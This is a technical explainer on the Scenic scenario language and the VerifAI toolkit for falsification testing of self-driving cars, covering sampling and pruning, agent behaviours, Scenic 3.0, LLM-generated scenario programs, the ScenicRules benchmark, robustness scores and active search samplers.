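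That is true if the sampler decides once per scene whether to apply the requirement, and keeps that decision until it has an acceptable scene. Suppose p is 0.5 and the condition holds in 1 of 50 unrestricted scenes. Half of the finished scenes satisfy the condition because the requirement applied to them, and a few of the others satisfy it by chance, which makes 51%. But the formal definition in the paper treats the decision as part of each run and discards runs that violate a requirement. The sampler then discards most of the runs in which the requirement applied and keeps all of those in which it did not. Of every 100 runs, 51 survive and only 2 of them satisfy the condition, or about 4%. The difference matters only for rare conditions, but engineers are most likely to want a soft requirement for those.

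### Rejection sampling

Scenic produces a scene by rejection sampling. It runs the program, checks the requirements and starts again if any of them fails. This yields exactly the distribution in the formula above and works for any condition that a computer can check, but it can take many attempts, and it never stops if the requirements have probability zero.

If a requirement holds in 1 of 50 random scenes, Scenic needs an average of 50 draws to get one accepted scene, though about one scene in twenty takes more than 150. A test set of 1,000 scenes takes about 50,000 draws. Adding a second, independent requirement that holds just as rarely raises the average to 2,500 draws per scene. Each draw takes fairly little compute, because Scenic checks the geometry of a static scene before the simulator renders anything.

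Careful use of specifiers avoids many rejections. The bumper-to-bumper traffic program, which is about 20 lines long, builds three lanes by placing each car ahead of another with a random gap, rather than scattering cars over the map and rejecting every scene in which they don't form lanes. The parking program similarly picks a point `on visible curb`. Picking a point anywhere on the kerb would also work, since Scenic rejects scenes in which the car is out of view, but nearly all the points would fall on distant streets and be rejected.

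The two versions describe slightly different distributions. For example, the ego car might have only two possible positions, one with 60 metres of visible kerb and one with 20. With `on visible curb`, Scenic first picks one of the positions with equal probability, then a point on the kerb visible from there. If it instead picks a point from the entire kerb and rejects scenes where that point is out of view, it keeps the first position three times as often as the second. Neither version is wrong, but an engineer who rewrites a program for speed may change what it tests.

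### Pruning

Before it starts sampling, Scenic also looks for positions that are certain to violate a requirement and removes them. This shrinks the space it samples from without changing the distribution. According to Scenic's documentation, the compiler does this pruning when it builds the scenario, whereas the code in a `require` statement runs each time Scenic samples a scene.

The simplest technique concerns containment. If a car's centre is uniformly distributed over a region R, and the whole car must lie inside a region C, the centre cannot be too close to the edge of C. Scenic restricts it to

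R ∩ erode(C, r)

where r is a lower bound on the distance from the car's centre to the edge of its bounding box, and "erode" shaves a strip of width r off the region. On a road 7 metres wide, a car 1.8 metres wide can have its centre only in the middle 5.2 metres, so pruning removes about a quarter of the road. Some of the remaining positions may still fail, for instance when the car stands at an angle, and rejection deals with those.

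Pruning by orientation applies when a program limits both the distance between two objects and the angle between their headings. The map divides the roads into polygons, each with a single direction of traffic. For each polygon P, Scenic finds all polygons Q₁, Q₂ and so on whose direction fits the required angle, with some tolerance for cars that are not perfectly aligned. If the two objects can be at most M metres apart, it keeps only

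P ∩ dilate(Q₁ ∪ Q₂ ∪ …, M)

where "dilate" extends a region by M metres on every side. Anywhere else in P, the second object would have no permissible place within reach.

Pruning can help a lot when the requirement can be met on only a small part of the map. Suppose the requirement above, which holds in 1 of 50 draws, is that another car within 30 metres faces the opposite way. Suppose also that two-way streets make up 10% of the road area, and that the requirement holds in a fifth of the draws there and never elsewhere, which gives 0.1 × 0.2 = 1/50. If pruning removes all the one-way streets, the requirement holds in one draw out of five, and the expected number of draws per scene falls from 50 to 5.

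Scenic can also rule out places by width, since three lanes of traffic do not fit on a single-lane road. It can infer the arrangement's minimum width from the `offset by` specifiers, and it then searches the map for narrower polygons. A narrow polygon may still hold part of the arrangement if another polygon nearby can hold the rest, so Scenic keeps only the parts of it that lie within M metres of another polygon. The 2020 paper adds a technique for programs in which cars move. For example, a car that must reach a junction within 10 seconds and never exceeds 15 metres per second has to start within 150 metres of it.

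All of this relies on Scenic's rule that, outside the code that controls moving agents, an `if` statement may not depend on a random value. The compiler can therefore determine, without running the program, which geometric relationships every scene will contain.

In the group's experiments, every reasonable program needed at most several hundred draws per scene, which took a few seconds. That is fast enough for testing, since rendering and driving through a scene also take time, but the group chose these programs itself and wrote them with Scenic's strengths in mind. Pruning could reduce the number of draws by a factor of 3 or more. A factor of 3 would reduce the draws for the 1-in-50 requirement from 50 to about 17.

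*Concretization of Abstract Traffic Scene Specifications Using Metaheuristic Search* (2023) is less favourable to Scenic. It compares a metaheuristic search, which starts from candidate scenes and gradually improves them until they fit a description, with several ways of using Scenic. Scenic was generally faster for scenes with two or three actors, but the search succeeded significantly more often for every combination of map and scene size tested. Such a search looks like the better choice for an engineer who needs just one scene that satisfies many conditions. It does not replace sampling when the probabilities matter, because it is not designed to return scenes in the proportions that a program specifies.

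### Where the distribution comes from

Scenic samples scenes from the distribution the engineer writes, but it cannot check whether that distribution resembles real traffic. In the 2018 experiments, the colours of cars followed real statistics, but the models were drawn with equal probability from the 13 the game offered. If a car fails in 3% of the scenes from such a program, that figure estimates its failure rate on real roads only to the extent that somebody has fitted the distribution to data. Scenic allows this, for instance for the distance between two cars.

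A test will miss any failure that requires a scene the program can't generate, such as one with a parked car tilted by 40 degrees. It can also miss failures that occur only in rare scenes. If a failure depends on a combination that comes up once in 10,000 scenes, a test of 1,000 scenes has less than a 10% chance of including it. Engineers can write a separate program for a rare case they already suspect, or let VerifAI's search algorithms choose some parameters instead of giving them a fixed distribution.

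Users still have to decide which Scenic programs to write. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for self-driving cars, generates them automatically. It uses Scenic because the language can vary the parameters of a situation at random. With up to three other road users, there are more than a million combinations of road-user types, manoeuvres and relative positions. The benchmark describes each program by a list of such attributes and repeatedly adds the program that differs most from those already chosen. This spreads the tests across the combinations that the generator can express.

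## Scenic programs with moving agents, three-dimensional shapes and text as their source

The first version of Scenic could place a badly parked car at the kerb but could not make it pull out into traffic. Fremont and colleagues added movement in the extended version of 2020. An agent is an object that acts over time. The engineer gives each agent a behaviour, a function that chooses its actions at every time step of the simulation. Actions, such as setting the steering angle or switching on the headlights, are instantaneous.

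### A car that brakes when another cuts in

This behaviour keeps a car in its lane and brakes for anything that gets too close in front of it:

```
behavior FollowAndBrake():
    try:
        do FollowLaneBehavior(target_speed=10)
    interrupt when withinDistanceToObjsInLane(self, 8):
        take SetBrakeAction(1)
```

The `do` statement runs another behaviour, in this case one from Scenic's driving library that follows the lane at 10 metres per second. At the start of every time step, Scenic checks the condition after `interrupt when`, which is true if an object is within 8 metres ahead in the same lane. If it is true, Scenic suspends lane following and runs the last line. The `take` statement sends an action to the simulator and pauses the behaviour until the next step.

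Suppose a step lasts a tenth of a second and full braking slows the car by 0.8 m/s per step. Another car, driving at a steady 8 m/s in the next lane, cuts in.

| Step | Gap (m) | Speed (m/s) | Other car | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.10 | 10.0 | next lane | follow lane |
| 1 | 7.90 | 10.0 | same lane | full brake |
| 2 | 7.74 | 9.2 | same lane | full brake |
| 3 | 7.66 | 8.4 | same lane | full brake |
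| 4 | 7.66 | 7.6 | same lane | full brake |
| 5 | 7.74 | 6.8 | same lane | full brake |
| 6 | 7.90 | 6.0 | same lane | full brake |
| 7 | 8.14 | 5.2 | same lane | follow lane |

At step 1 the other car has crossed the line. Scenic suspends lane following and sends the brake action to the simulator, which advances by a tenth of a second and returns the new positions and speeds. The gap keeps shrinking for two steps because the braking car is still faster. By step 7 the gap is more than 8 metres, so lane following resumes where it stopped. The car then accelerates towards 10 m/s, catches up and brakes hard again. An engineer who wants the car to settle in behind the other one, as a human driver would, has to program that behaviour.

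The other car has its own behaviour. At each step, Scenic collects the actions of all agents before it advances the simulator. The driving system under test usually controls the ego car, while Scenic's behaviours control the other agents.

Scenic draws the random values in a behaviour during the simulation. A braking distance drawn on a behaviour's first line stays the same for the whole run, but a braking strength drawn inside a loop changes at every step.

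### Priorities and guards

A behaviour can have several interrupts, and later ones take precedence over earlier ones. In one example from Fremont and colleagues, a car follows its lane, starts to overtake when an obstacle is less than 20 metres ahead, and switches to collision avoidance when a crash is less than 5 seconds away. If this happens during overtaking, the car avoids the collision, finishes overtaking, and then returns to lane following. Without changing the original code, an engineer can wrap this behaviour in another `try` and add an outer interrupt, which takes priority and could, for example, make the car stop suddenly for five seconds in a certain area.

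A car that has swerved onto the hard shoulder can't simply resume lane following, because it is no longer in a lane. Behaviours can therefore have preconditions, which Scenic checks when they start, and invariants, which it checks at every step. If one of these fails, Scenic discards the simulation by default, but the engineer can instead catch the error and run another behaviour that steers the car back onto the road.

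### Monitors and combined scenarios

The `require` statement can also check conditions over the course of a simulation. `require always` discards any simulation in which a condition fails at some step, and `require eventually` discards any in which it never holds. For more complicated conditions, the engineer writes a monitor, a function that runs alongside the agents and tracks events, such as which cars have already entered a junction.

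These requirements select which simulations count as tests. They are separate from the specification φ, and a discarded run is not a failure of the car. They also take far longer to check than requirements on a static scene, because Scenic has to simulate a run before it can reject it. *ScenicRules* reports about 20 seconds per simulated test. At that speed, a `require eventually` condition that holds in 1 of 50 runs would take about 17 minutes per usable run.

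Scenic programs can also combine whole scenarios. An engineer can define a `ParkedCar` scenario once and run two copies at the same time or one after another, or interrupt a car-following scenario so that the parked car pulls out. `do choose` picks at random from the listed scenarios whose preconditions hold. For example, a driver can run a red light only at a junction, and a car can park on the shoulder only where the road has one. `do shuffle` runs all the scenarios in a list in random order. With these constructs, a program can describe a long drive through a city as a series of incidents.

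### Scenic 3.0

Until 2023 Scenic treated the world as flat and every object as a rectangle. *GzScenic* (2021), an outside project that connects Scenic to the robot simulator Gazebo, notes that Scenic could not arrange objects in three dimensions. *3D Environment Modeling for Falsification and Beyond with Scenic 3.0* (Vin, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2023) describes the errors this caused. Scenic could not generate a robot vacuum cleaner under a table, or a chair tucked in under one, because it counted overlapping rectangles as a collision. It also ignored objects blocking a line of sight, so it counted a car hidden behind a building as visible. That is a serious error in training data for a camera system, and the researchers had been removing the mislabelled images by hand.

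In Scenic 3.0 an object can have any shape that a mesh of triangles can represent, and the collision check uses the actual shapes. To check whether an object is visible, Scenic traces rays from the viewer towards it and tests whether anything blocks them. The user sets the density of the rays, and if it is too low, they could miss a thin object. Checks on meshes are slow, so Scenic tries quicker tests first, which can make sampling 10 to 1,000 times faster.

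A third dimension also made some old phrases ambiguous. An aeroplane "facing toward" a runway might be level or have its nose down, so `facing toward` now sets only the compass direction, and `facing directly toward` also sets the pitch. `on` used to place an object's centre on a surface, which would sink a chair halfway into the floor. It now places the object's bottom on the surface. Scenic 3.0 also relaxes the ban on using two specifiers for one position. For two cars on an uneven mountain road, an engineer can combine `ahead of`, which sets the distance between them, with `on`, which moves the second car vertically onto the slope.

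The new version accepts requirements in full linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "until". The condition that cars A and B stay out of a junction until car C has entered used to need an eight-line monitor and now takes one `require` statement. In another example, the researchers wanted images of a car that emerges late from behind buildings, since these are the hardest for a perception system:

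```
require (not ego can see car) until distance to car < 75
```

This line depends on the new visibility check as well as the new logic.

Vin and colleagues tested the default controller of the iRobot Create, a robot vacuum, in a simulated room with a dining table, chairs, a couch and a varying number of toys. The specification required the robot to clean more than a third of the room within five minutes. They ran 25 simulations at each of six toy counts, from 0 to 16. Performance fell as toys were added, and with 16 toys the robot failed in 11 of 25 runs (44%). With so few runs, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about a quarter to two thirds. Scenic 2 could not have generated many of these rooms.

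Scenic's pruning methods were still two-dimensional in 2023, and the researchers listed three-dimensional ones as future work. According to Scenic's documentation, the new syntax is not completely compatible with the old, so upgrading can require changes to existing programs. For example, `Car` has become `new Car` wherever a program creates an object.

### One program, several simulators

Scenic determines positions and actions, and the simulator handles physics and graphics. To connect a new simulator, an engineer writes a world model and interface code. The world model is a library like the one the parked-car program imports. For moving agents, it also defines the actions they can take, as Scenic's *Interfacing to New Simulators* explains. The interface code passes scenes and actions to the simulator and reads its state back at every step.

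A program written for one simulator's world model runs only on that simulator. Scenic's general driving library avoids this by providing generic cars, pedestrians, lanes and behaviours that several simulators support. Fremont and colleagues ran the same driving program unchanged in two simulators, CARLA and LGSVL. Scenic also has a simple built-in simulator, described in *Supported Simulators*, that runs such programs and draws the scene from above, so engineers can debug without installing anything else.

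Scenic programs can still depend on names and assets specific to certain simulators. A program that uses the vehicle `vehicle.lincoln.mkz_2017` or one of CARLA's weather presets works only with simulators that support those names. In *David vs. Goliath*, Bauerfeind, Salarpour and colleagues (2025) had to substantially adapt 33 of Scenic's example programs for Grand Theft Auto V to run them in CARLA, because the programs used classes and features of the game. A program that runs unchanged on two simulators may still produce different traces, because the simulators model tyres and brakes differently.

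### Turning crash reports into programs

Writing Scenic takes practice, and a language model seems an obvious shortcut. The difficulty in 2024 was that models had hardly seen any Scenic. Elmaaroufi, Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Probabilistic Scenario Programs from Natural Language*, counted fewer than 30 public programs, far too few to train on. Their system, ScenarioNL, later renamed ScenicNL, starts from more than 500 reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles collected over five years about crashes involving self-driving vehicles. It works in five steps:

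1. The model plays three crash-reconstruction experts who debate which objects matter. In one case, an "expert" listed the car's right rear fender as an object of its own, and the final list kept only the car and a cyclist.
2. The model lists what the report leaves out, such as speeds, positions and the weather.
3. The experts debate the answers and give a probability distribution where the report is silent.
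4. The model writes the program in parts, with similar programs as examples and with restrictions on which words it may produce.
5. The Scenic compiler checks each part and returns any errors to the model, which tries again. The system then runs the assembled program in CARLA and handles errors in the same way.

Step 3 suits Scenic well, because the resulting program covers many crashes that fit the report. But the distributions are guesses by a language model. In the published example, the cyclist's speed follows a normal distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 1. Scenic uses metres per second, so the mean is 36 km/h, which is fast for a cyclist in a city.

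ScenarioNL's programs were syntactically correct 90% of the time, against 0 to 26% for simpler ways of prompting. Each took about 110 seconds to generate. Human raters gave them 4.1 out of 5 for accuracy. The comparison somewhat overstates the system's advantage, because the simpler methods got no compiler feedback and might have done much better with it. One of those methods, giving the model the most similar example programs, scored 3.9 for accuracy but produced correct syntax only 1% of the time, so most of the measured gain was in syntax. The raters judged only programs from the "easy" reports, in which a single road user is moving. CARLA had no suitable maps for most of the medium reports, and the hard ones needed further prompting to break manoeuvres such as overtaking into simple steps.

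### ScenicRules and conflicting rules

The ScenicRules benchmark, from Berkeley and Iowa State University, uses some of those hard reports. Its developers summarised each report in a paragraph and gave the summary to Gemini 2.5 Flash with a guide to Scenic's syntax and a few worked examples. The model wrote a program in about 30 seconds, and a person then made corrections, usually minor. Most of the remaining errors involved complicated positions or behaviours. The benchmark contains 27 of these near-accident programs. The published experiments also use 200 automatically generated programs with ordinary traffic, and ScenicRules' *Scenarios* page now lists 300.

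The benchmark's 19 driving rules set it apart. They cover collisions, lanes, distances, speed, progress and comfort. A car sometimes has to break one rule to keep another. For example, when a scooter rider fell in front of a Waymo car, the car swerved into the next lane and avoided a collision. A test that treats all rules equally would score the swerve no better than hitting the rider.

*ScenicRules* sorts the rules into groups and ranks the groups. Safety-critical rules come first, then rules about staying on the correct part of the road. Progress and comfort come last. Each rule r has the weight

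2^m, where m is the number of rules that rank below r,

and the error value of a run is the sum of the weights of all the rules it breaks. With four rules, of which the last two rank equally, the weights are 8, 4, 1 and 1. Breaking only the top rule costs 8, which is more than the 6 for breaking the other three together. This holds for any number of rules, so no pile of minor offences can outweigh a collision. Users can change the order, for example to let an ambulance drive against the traffic. The error value ignores how badly a run breaks a rule, but the benchmark records this separately. For a collision, it uses the kinetic energy involved.

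The researchers checked their ranking against a data set in which people had chosen the better of two ways to drive through the same situation. The rules matched the majority's choice in 80.9% of cases, which is close to the practical limit, since individual people typically agree with the majority about 84% of the time. One mismatch involved pedestrians who walked up close to the car. Under the rules, swerving to keep a distance ranked higher, but most people preferred the car to hold its course, presumably because the pedestrians had caused the problem. The researchers could not use the data to check the rules on progress and comfort.

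They then used VerifAI to test two simple driving programs, one following hand-written rules and one trained by trial and error. Between 77% and 99% of the runs broke at least one rule, but driving too close to another car counts as a violation, so these percentages are a poor measure of crashes. The error values, on a scale where 1 means breaking every rule, are more informative. In scenarios without pedestrians or cyclists, the near-accident programs raised the average error from 0.13 to 0.47 for the hand-written driver and from 0.13 to 0.25 for the trained one. In scenarios with pedestrians or cyclists, the trained driver did slightly better in the near-accidents than in ordinary traffic, so reconstructed crashes are not always the harder test.

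### How often generated programs run and match

Bauerfeind and colleagues point out that a program can compile and still be useless, since the compiler accepts a file containing only comments. They cite a small model trained specially on Scenic, whose programs compiled 99.9% of the time, but only 58.7% of those that compiled produced a simulation. For their own study, they collected 146 pairs of descriptions and programs, set aside 30 as a test, and tried 13 language models. Eleven researchers compared the simulations from five of the models with the descriptions.

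In *Chat2Scenic*, Gao, Miao and colleagues (2026) used a harder test of 123 scenarios, mostly from United Nations vehicle regulations and US crash data. Their system splits a description into the road layout, the ego car, each other object and any final conditions. It then writes the code in that order, so the model has the earlier code as input when it writes each new part. They also ran two older systems on the same test with the same model, Gemini 3 Flash.

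| Study | System | Programs that run | Match with the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elmaaroufi and colleagues | ScenarioNL | 90% (syntax only) | 4.1 out of 5, easy reports only |
| Bauerfeind and colleagues | NL2Scenic with GPT-4o | 20 of 30 | 53 out of 100 |
| Bauerfeind and colleagues | NL2Scenic with Qwen2.5Coder 14B | 23 of 30 | about 46 out of 100 |
| Gao and colleagues | Chat2Scenic | 76% | 76% of what runs, 58% overall |
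| Gao and colleagues | ChatScene | 30% | 37% of what runs, 11% overall |
| Gao and colleagues | NL2Scenic | 16% | 67% of what runs, 11% overall |

For comparison, programs written or edited by people scored 94 out of 100 in the study by Bauerfeind and colleagues. The models that produced more working simulations did not always produce better ones. A tiny model with 1.5 billion parameters produced 21, more than GPT-4o, but these simulations often left out important elements or added unwanted ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced only 11, mostly of easy and static scenes, but their quality was high. Across the five models, the experts awarded 67% of the possible points for easy descriptions, 47% for medium ones and 24% for hard ones.

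Rates from different tests are not comparable. NL2Scenic produced simulations for up to 77% of the descriptions in its own test but only 16% in the test by Gao and colleagues, who had an interest in their own system performing better.

Even the 58% for Chat2Scenic overstates how useful its programs are for safety testing, because it averages the scores for the road, traffic signs, construction zones, objects and weather. A program can do well on most of these while the cars do the wrong thing. Objects, including the moving ones, matched the description only 58% of the time in programs that ran, or about 44% if programs that failed to run count as zero. For now, an engineer who wants to test a car against a cut-in has to watch the simulation to check that the cut-in happens.

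Code examples helped the model write working programs more than documentation did. Without guidance, Gemini 3 Flash produced no working programs in 123 attempts. Adding similar code examples to Gao and colleagues' other prompting techniques raised the rate of working programs from 54% to 76%, but also adding Scenic's documentation lowered it to 57%. Unlike ScenarioNL in 2024, Chat2Scenic did not yet run its programs and return the errors to the model. Gao and colleagues plan to add this step, which should raise the rates, as should newer models.

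## How VerifAI scores simulations and searches for failures

VerifAI runs the same loop no matter who wrote the Scenic program. A sampler picks a point in the semantic feature space, the simulator simulates it and returns a trace, and a monitor turns the trace into a score. VerifAI records the test, and the sampler picks the next point. An active sampler uses the scores of earlier tests to pick it, while a passive sampler ignores them. VerifAI stores failing tests in the error table, which engineers use to diagnose failures.

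An engineer can also define the feature space in Python, as a list of ranges and options. VerifAI's *Basic Usage* does this for the traffic cone scenario. The car's reaction time ranges from 0.7 to 1 second, and the broken-down car's colour ranges from 0.5 to 1 for red, 0.25 to 0.75 for green, and 0 to 0.5 for blue. These colours are mostly oranges, browns and dull yellows, with no white, black or blue. A search of this space is therefore well suited to finding problems with orange cars but cannot find problems with white ones.

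### The robustness value

A pass/fail result gives a sampler little information to guide its search. If a car passes an obstacle at 20 metres in one run and at 2.6 metres in another, both runs satisfy a rule requiring at least 2.5 metres, but the second is much closer to breaking it. VerifAI can therefore compute a robustness value ρ for formulas in metric temporal logic. This value is positive when the trace satisfies the formula, negative when the trace violates it, and zero in borderline cases.

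The definition follows the structure of the formula. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the standard rules:

| Formula | ρ at time t |
|---|---|
| x > c | x(t) − c |
| not φ | −ρ(φ) at t |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ) at t |
| always φ, within a time window | the lowest ρ(φ) at any time in the window |
| eventually φ, within a time window | the highest ρ(φ) at any time in the window |

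Suppose the formula is "always more than 2.5 metres from the obstacle", and the car is 6.0, 3.1, 2.2 and 4.0 metres away at the four moments in a trace. Subtracting 2.5 gives 3.5, 0.6, −0.3 and 1.5. "Always" takes the lowest of these, so ρ = −0.3, which means the car came 30 centimetres too close.

The other rules work the same way. "Eventually more than 5 metres" has margins of 1.0, −1.9, −2.8 and −1.0, so its score is the highest, 1.0. Joining the two formulas with "and" gives the smaller of their scores, −0.3. Operators can also be nested, as in "eventually, always more than 2.5 metres", which requires the car to reach a moment from which it keeps its distance for the rest of the run. The lowest margins from each of the four moments to the end are −0.3, −0.3, −0.3 and 1.5. The highest of these is 1.5, so the trace satisfies this weaker formula.

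Searching for a failure means searching for the lowest ρ, and how well that works depends on the formula. With the "always" operator, the score depends only on the worst moment, so a car that is 30 centimetres too close for a tenth of a second scores the same as one that is 30 centimetres too close for a minute.

Mixing units in a formula causes another problem. Suppose a formula requires a car to stay below 120 mph and its engine below 4,750 rpm, and a run peaks at 80 mph and 4,700 rpm. The margins are 40 and 50, so ρ is 40, and the search focuses on speed even though the engine is only 1% below its limit. Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, call this the scale problem. ForeSee, one of the tools they describe, avoids it by picking one part of the formula at a time to score numerically. In VerifAI, an engineer can divide each quantity by its limit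 before scoring.

ρ can also be flat. A gear is either engaged or not, so a formula about gears yields only a few different values, and most changes to the input leave ρ where it was. The same happens with a custom monitor that returns only true or false. One of the monitors in *Basic Usage* checks whether a network's label is correct, and the falsifier there counts anything below 0.5 as a failure. Until such a search hits its first failure, every test has the same score.

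Finally, a small change in the scene can make ρ jump. If moving a cone by a centimetre makes a network stop detecting it, the car's path may change completely, and tests on one side of the jump give no indication of what happens on the other.

### Random points and Halton sequences

The simplest sampler draws every parameter uniformly at random. It doesn't use scores, so flat or jumping scores don't affect it. Its tests are also independent, so the share that fail estimates how much of the space fails and can support a statistical bound. But it can take many tests to find a rare failure. If a failure requires each of three parameters to lie in a particular tenth of its range, one test in 1,000 will find it on average, or one in 100,000 with five such parameters.

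Random points also leave gaps and clusters. A Halton sequence spreads them more evenly. For the first parameter, the sampler writes the test number in binary, reverses the digits and puts them after the point. Test 6 is 110 in binary, which becomes 0.011, or 3/8. The first seven values are 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8, 3/8 and 7/8. If the parameter is the time of day between 6:00 and 18:00, the tests run at 12:00, 9:00, 15:00, 7:30, 13:30, 10:30 and 16:30, so each new test falls into one of the largest remaining gaps. The second parameter uses base 3 instead of base 2, the third uses base 5, and so on through the prime numbers.

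Dreossi and colleagues found Halton sequences effective for falsification. They suit a first look at a space with a handful of parameters, but in many dimensions the plain version covers the space poorly. The tenth and eleventh parameters, for example, use bases 29 and 31, and for the first 28 tests both rise in small, nearly equal steps, so those tests never combine a high value of one with a low value of the other.

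### Simulated annealing, cross-entropy and Bayesian optimisation

Simulated annealing starts from one point and repeatedly tries a neighbouring point. If the neighbour has a lower ρ, the search moves there. If its ρ is higher by Δ, the search still moves there with probability exp(−Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls over time. For Δ = 0.5, that probability is 61% at T = 1 but below 1% at T = 0.1. Accepting increases in ρ early on lets the search leave a shallow minimum, and rarely accepting them later makes it settle in a deep one.

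Simulated annealing works when ρ changes gradually. Where ρ is flat, Δ is zero, so the search accepts every move and moves at random. The method also needs many simulations, many of which differ little from the one before. The 2019 paper lists it among the passive samplers, but it needs the score to decide whether to accept a move, and VerifAI's *Search Techniques* lists it as active.

Cross-entropy sampling changes the distribution it draws from. VerifAI's version splits each parameter's range into equal buckets. For example, if the gap between two cars can be 5 to 15 metres, five buckets would each cover 2 metres and start with a probability of 20%. In the textbook form, the sampler runs, say, 100 simulations and keeps the ten with the lowest ρ. If seven of those had a gap between 5 and 7 metres, that bucket's probability rises to 70%. Practical versions mix in some of the old distribution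 so no bucket drops to zero. After a few rounds, most tests come from the region where the system fails.

Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn describe the cross-entropy method as a form of adaptive importance sampling in *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation*. Importance sampling estimates the probability of rare events by making them happen more often, then weighting the results to correct for the change. A falsifier can skip the weights because it needs only one counterexample.

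Cross-entropy sampling handles many parameters fairly well, since each one adds only a few buckets. But because it treats parameters separately, it can overlook combinations that cause failures. Suppose a car fails when gap and speed are both high or both low. High and low gaps then fail equally often, as do high and low speeds, so the probabilities hardly change. The results also depend on which failures the sampler finds first. If they all come from one region, it concentrates there and returns hundreds of near-copies of one failure while missing another kind elsewhere. Near-copies are useful for retraining a network on a known weakness, but not for finding out how many weaknesses it has.

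Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to all the tests so far. For every untested point, the model predicts ρ and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The sampler picks a point where the prediction is low or the uncertainty is high, simulates it and updates the model. This keeps the number of tests low, so the method is attractive when a simulation takes minutes and there are few parameters. The usual models assume that nearby points have similar scores, so they predict poorly where ρ jumps. They also need far more data when there are many parameters, and the calculation becomes slow after a few thousand tests.

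### The multi-armed bandit sampler

VerifAI gained another active sampler in 2021. According to VerifAI's *Multi-Objective Falsification*, its purpose is to make the search less sensitive to the first results. Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*, start from the buckets of the cross-entropy sampler and treat each one like a slot machine with unknown odds. A gambler has to divide a limited number of plays between the machine that has paid best so far and machines that have hardly had a chance. For each bucket j, the sampler computes

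Q = μ + √(2 ln t / T)

where μ is the share of tests in the bucket that failed, T is the number of tests in the bucket and t is the number of tests overall. For each parameter, it takes the bucket with the highest Q and draws a random value inside it.

Suppose 100 tests have run. One bucket has had 40 of them, with ten failures, so its Q = 0.25 + 0.48 = 0.73. A second bucket has had only five, with no failures, so its Q = 0 + 1.36 = 1.36. The next test goes to the second bucket because its Q is higher. If tests there keep passing, its bonus shrinks with each one, and the sampler returns to the first bucket.

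In driving scenarios, the bandit sampler found more counterexamples than the Halton sampler. It found slightly fewer than the cross-entropy sampler, but they were more varied. That probably makes it the better choice for a first round of debugging, since an engineer learns more from ten different failures than from a thousand similar ones. Like cross-entropy, it treats each parameter separately, so it has difficulty finding failures that depend on a combination of parameters.

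### External parameters

Scenic originally had no way to work with active samplers. A program defined one fixed distribution, whereas an active sampler has to change the distribution as results come in. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, solved this by adding external parameters, whose values come from a sampler outside Scenic. With a driving library loaded, a program can look like this:

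```
param verifaiSamplerType = 'ce'
ego = new Car
other = new Car ahead of ego by VerifaiRange(5, 15)
```

VerifAI's cross-entropy sampler picks the gap, and Scenic draws everything else, such as the cars' position, models and colours, from its usual distribution. Without the first line, VerifAI uses a Halton sequence. An engineer who suspects that short gaps are dangerous can start the cross-entropy search from a distribution that favours them. Scenic converts this distribution into bucket probabilities.

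For each scene, VerifAI sets the external parameters first. The program is then equivalent to an ordinary one, and Scenic samples it by rejection as before. Rejected scenes are never simulated, so they have no score to give an active sampler. By default, the sampler receives a special value that marks the rejection. Scenic lets the engineer choose a different value, but a very low number would look like a serious failure and attract the search to scenes that cannot exist.

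Mixing the two kinds of parameter also makes the score noisier. A gap of 6 metres may lead to a crash with one car model and not with another, so the sampler gets different values of ρ for the same gap. Once an active sampler chooses a parameter, the share of failing tests no longer estimates how often the system fails under the distribution the engineer wrote.

### The first demonstrations

The main falsification example in 2019 was the car that steers around traffic cones. Its formula required a minimum distance from the cones and no overshoot during the lane change. Active samplers guided by ρ found the crash with the orange car behind the cones. In their preprint, Dreossi and colleagues attribute the crash to missed cones and a late lane change. In the conference version, the network detects the orange car instead of the cones, so the car starts the lane change too early and completes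 only part of it. The difference matters for repairing the controller, because a safeguard against late lane changes would not prevent early ones.

A second example reconstructed a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2017. A self-driving Uber was going straight through a junction when a car turning left hit it. Two lanes of stopped traffic had blocked each driver's view. The researchers wrote a Scenic program that varied the cars' starting positions, and sampled scenes from it at random instead of actively searching for failures. The car going straight either kept its speed or braked hard when a simulated "smart intersection" warned it about the turning car. By repeating this with many starting positions, they could measure how early the warning must come for the car to avoid the crash reliably. The test didn't evaluate Uber's software, which was replaced by simple controllers, but it shows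 how one accident can be turned into many tests of a proposed safety device.

In the third, a small neural network had learned over 100,000 practice episodes to balance a pole on a moving cart. VerifAI varied the cart's starting position and rotation and the pole's mass and length. The controller failed in 38 of 1,000 tests. The paper describes the tests both as randomly sampled and as guided by the score used in training. If the search was guided, it may have tested dangerous settings more often than random sampling would, so 3.8% may overstate the controller's failure rate.

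The researchers also used the falsifier to find training settings that worked, by flipping the sign of the score. They trained a network to drive an underpowered car up a steep hill, while VerifAI varied the training algorithm and the amount of training data. A "failure" was now a setting that produced a network able to drive the car to the top.

### Several simulations and several objectives at once

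These examples used fairly simple simulators. In CARLA, a realistic driving simulator, one test can take a minute or more, and the sampler takes almost none of that time. Viswanadha and colleagues therefore let VerifAI run several simulators in parallel and collect the results in a single error table. They tested this on seven driving scenarios modelled on a list of typical pre-crash situations from the US road safety agency. In 30-minute searches, VerifAI completed 2.7 to 5.0 times as many tests with five simulators as with one, with an average of 3.9 times. Active samplers benefit a little less than this suggests, because they must choose each test without the results of those still running.

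The specification required the ego car's centre to stay at least 5 metres from the centre of every other vehicle. The researchers treat violations as approximate collisions or near-collisions. But the centres of cars passing each other in neighbouring 3.5-metre-wide lanes also come within 5 metres, so some counterexamples may show ordinary driving.

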